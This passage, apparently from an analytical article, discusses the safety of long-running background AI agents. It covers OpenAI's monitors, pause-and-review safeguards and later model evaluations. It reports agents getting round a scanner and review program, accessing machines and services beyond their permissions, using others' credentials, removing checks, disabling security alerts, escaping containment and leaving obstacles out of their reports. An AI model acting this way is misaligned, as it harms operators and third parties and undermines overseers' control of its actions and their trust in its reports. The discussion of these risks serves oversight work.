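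All three measure the quality of the work, not whether the agent kept to its instructions. An experiment on overreach would also have to account for agents that recognise they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models which reason a lot about how they will be graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. The test with the fake password might therefore exaggerate the danger, although OpenAI also found that models with better test results tended to behave better in real use.

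### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI made four kinds of changes when it brought back its long-running model. It built new tests from the failures it had observed, since its older tests had missed them. It trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs, because its models had been getting worse at this as the work went on. It built a monitor that reads the whole run instead of judging each action separately. If the run seems to be heading past a restriction, the monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let it continue if it was a false alarm. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect long sessions and see what the monitor had done.

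Outside research gives some support to the training on memory. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that as a conversation grows, models gradually stop obeying prohibitions but keep doing what they were told to do. Three models gradually stopped following a rule against bullet points, though a fourth followed it throughout. The speedrun fits this pattern, because the model broke a rule against posting anywhere but Slack and carried out a request to submit a pull request.

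Forgetting can't explain the case of the private solutions, because the scanner had just blocked the model and the model wrote that it was getting round the scanner. In *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, the blogger thezvi doubts that forgetting was the real problem in general. He thinks the model's goals overrode its instructions, and that better memory and monitoring catch more attempts without removing their cause. He still praised OpenAI for pausing the model and publishing what happened.

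OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions and that those they missed were all of low severity. It gives no counts, and a replayed model may not try the same thing again. OpenAI also rated the severity itself. In one missed case, the model tried without good reason to get into other employees' machines. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop, and only a timeout prevented this.

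OpenAI then restored limited access. By 20 July, several weeks later, it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards.

### Later models

OpenAI claims in *Path to Astra* that the safeguards in its products at the time would have prevented the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, received further training to respect restrictions. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 of its internal coding tasks, and Astra drew about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra never tried to get round the program that reviews Codex's actions, while Sol did so in 5% of cases.

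Astra also came closest to working for the long periods that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for. A model can apparently work for longer on request and still overstep less often than its predecessor. But the two findings come from different tasks, and OpenAI produced the figures on overstepping.

OpenAI warns in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra seems better behaved but is harder to monitor through its written reasoning.

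The GPT-6.2 models followed in November. OpenAI reports, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that they did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, particularly those of agents' work, but were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports. This matters more when the user has been away, because the report may be all she reads. If the agent gave up on one login test and didn't mention it, she would have to find out for herself.

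In December, OpenAI wrote that it was still working to extend its tests to longer interactions. Its audits, in which other agents search for ways to make a model misbehave, had found models using other people's credentials to finish a task and removing checks that blocked them. It also described an agent told not to send Slack messages that took this to include security alerts and disabled them. The agent was trying to follow an instruction, so training it to remember instructions better would not have prevented the mistake.

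Outsiders will soon be able to check some of these judgements. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that four independent organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, will get access to OpenAI's models, training data and monitoring systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. California has sued OpenAI over what it describes as 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", but no court has ruled on the claim yet.

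### More checking when nobody is waiting

Losing the waiting user could also make agents safer, because it leaves time for careful checks. Suppose a second model spends 20 seconds reviewing each of an agent's 90 commands, which adds half an hour to the job. If a developer is waiting, the delay costs $50 of her time. If she has gone home, the review costs only the computing. Companies that promise quick answers therefore have a reason to skip such checks, but that reason mostly doesn't apply to background agents.

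AINews' *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* reports that OpenAI's monitor for the agents its staff use had reviewed tens of millions of runs and flagged misbehaviour within 30 minutes. It found every incident that employees had reported, and others they had missed. A user waiting at a screen wouldn't accept a half-hour delay before each action, and a warning half an hour after a public post comes too late to prevent it. But an operator could hold a background agent's messages, uploads and purchases until the monitor had read the run so far.

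Such a hold works only if the agent sends its actions through the approved route. The speedrun model had found another route, so a company would still need a sandbox that the agent can't escape.

The main objection is that people also stop watching the agent. Experienced users of Claude Code already approve fewer actions individually, though they interrupt more often. A user who has gone home does neither, so the monitor may raise an alarm that nobody acts on.

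OpenAI had trouble stopping an agent even with staff on hand. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* that an agent in a training run reached an outside service on 20 September despite network restrictions. The monitor detected it after about 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but the run went on for about two and a half hours before anyone stopped it. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the kill switch had failed.

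An earlier incident took far longer to discover. On 18 June, an agent looking for information on public spending on medicines got unauthorised access to an Australian government health portal. OpenAI found out on 11 August, 54 days later. Mediafax also reports that some alerts were misread because people or programs assumed that an agent that failed to get its answer hadn't reached the outside service.

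False alarms also take up time. Suppose a company runs 1,000 background jobs and the agent does something harmful in ten of them. The monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly pauses 5% of the others, or about 50 jobs. Only about one alarm in seven is real. If someone needs ten minutes to come back to each paused job, the false alarms take up more than eight hours, and people who have dismissed six in a row may well dismiss the seventh without looking. OpenAI made the first version of its safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to reduce unnecessary interruptions, even though its model was built for work that can wait.

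The extra time also means a slower, more expensive model could check each paused job before anyone is disturbed. If it cleared 40 of the 50 false alarms and kept all nine real ones, nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. A job cleared this way might pause at 2:00 a.m. and be running again by 2:10.

Someone still has to deal with the jobs that stay paused, and that person may know little about what the agent has done. Chen and colleagues found that when agents handed over a blocked task, they almost always named the obstacle and the help they needed, but 35.7% of their reports only partly described their progress and what they had tested. A developer who gets such a report has to reconstruct the agent's work before she can safely tell it to continue.
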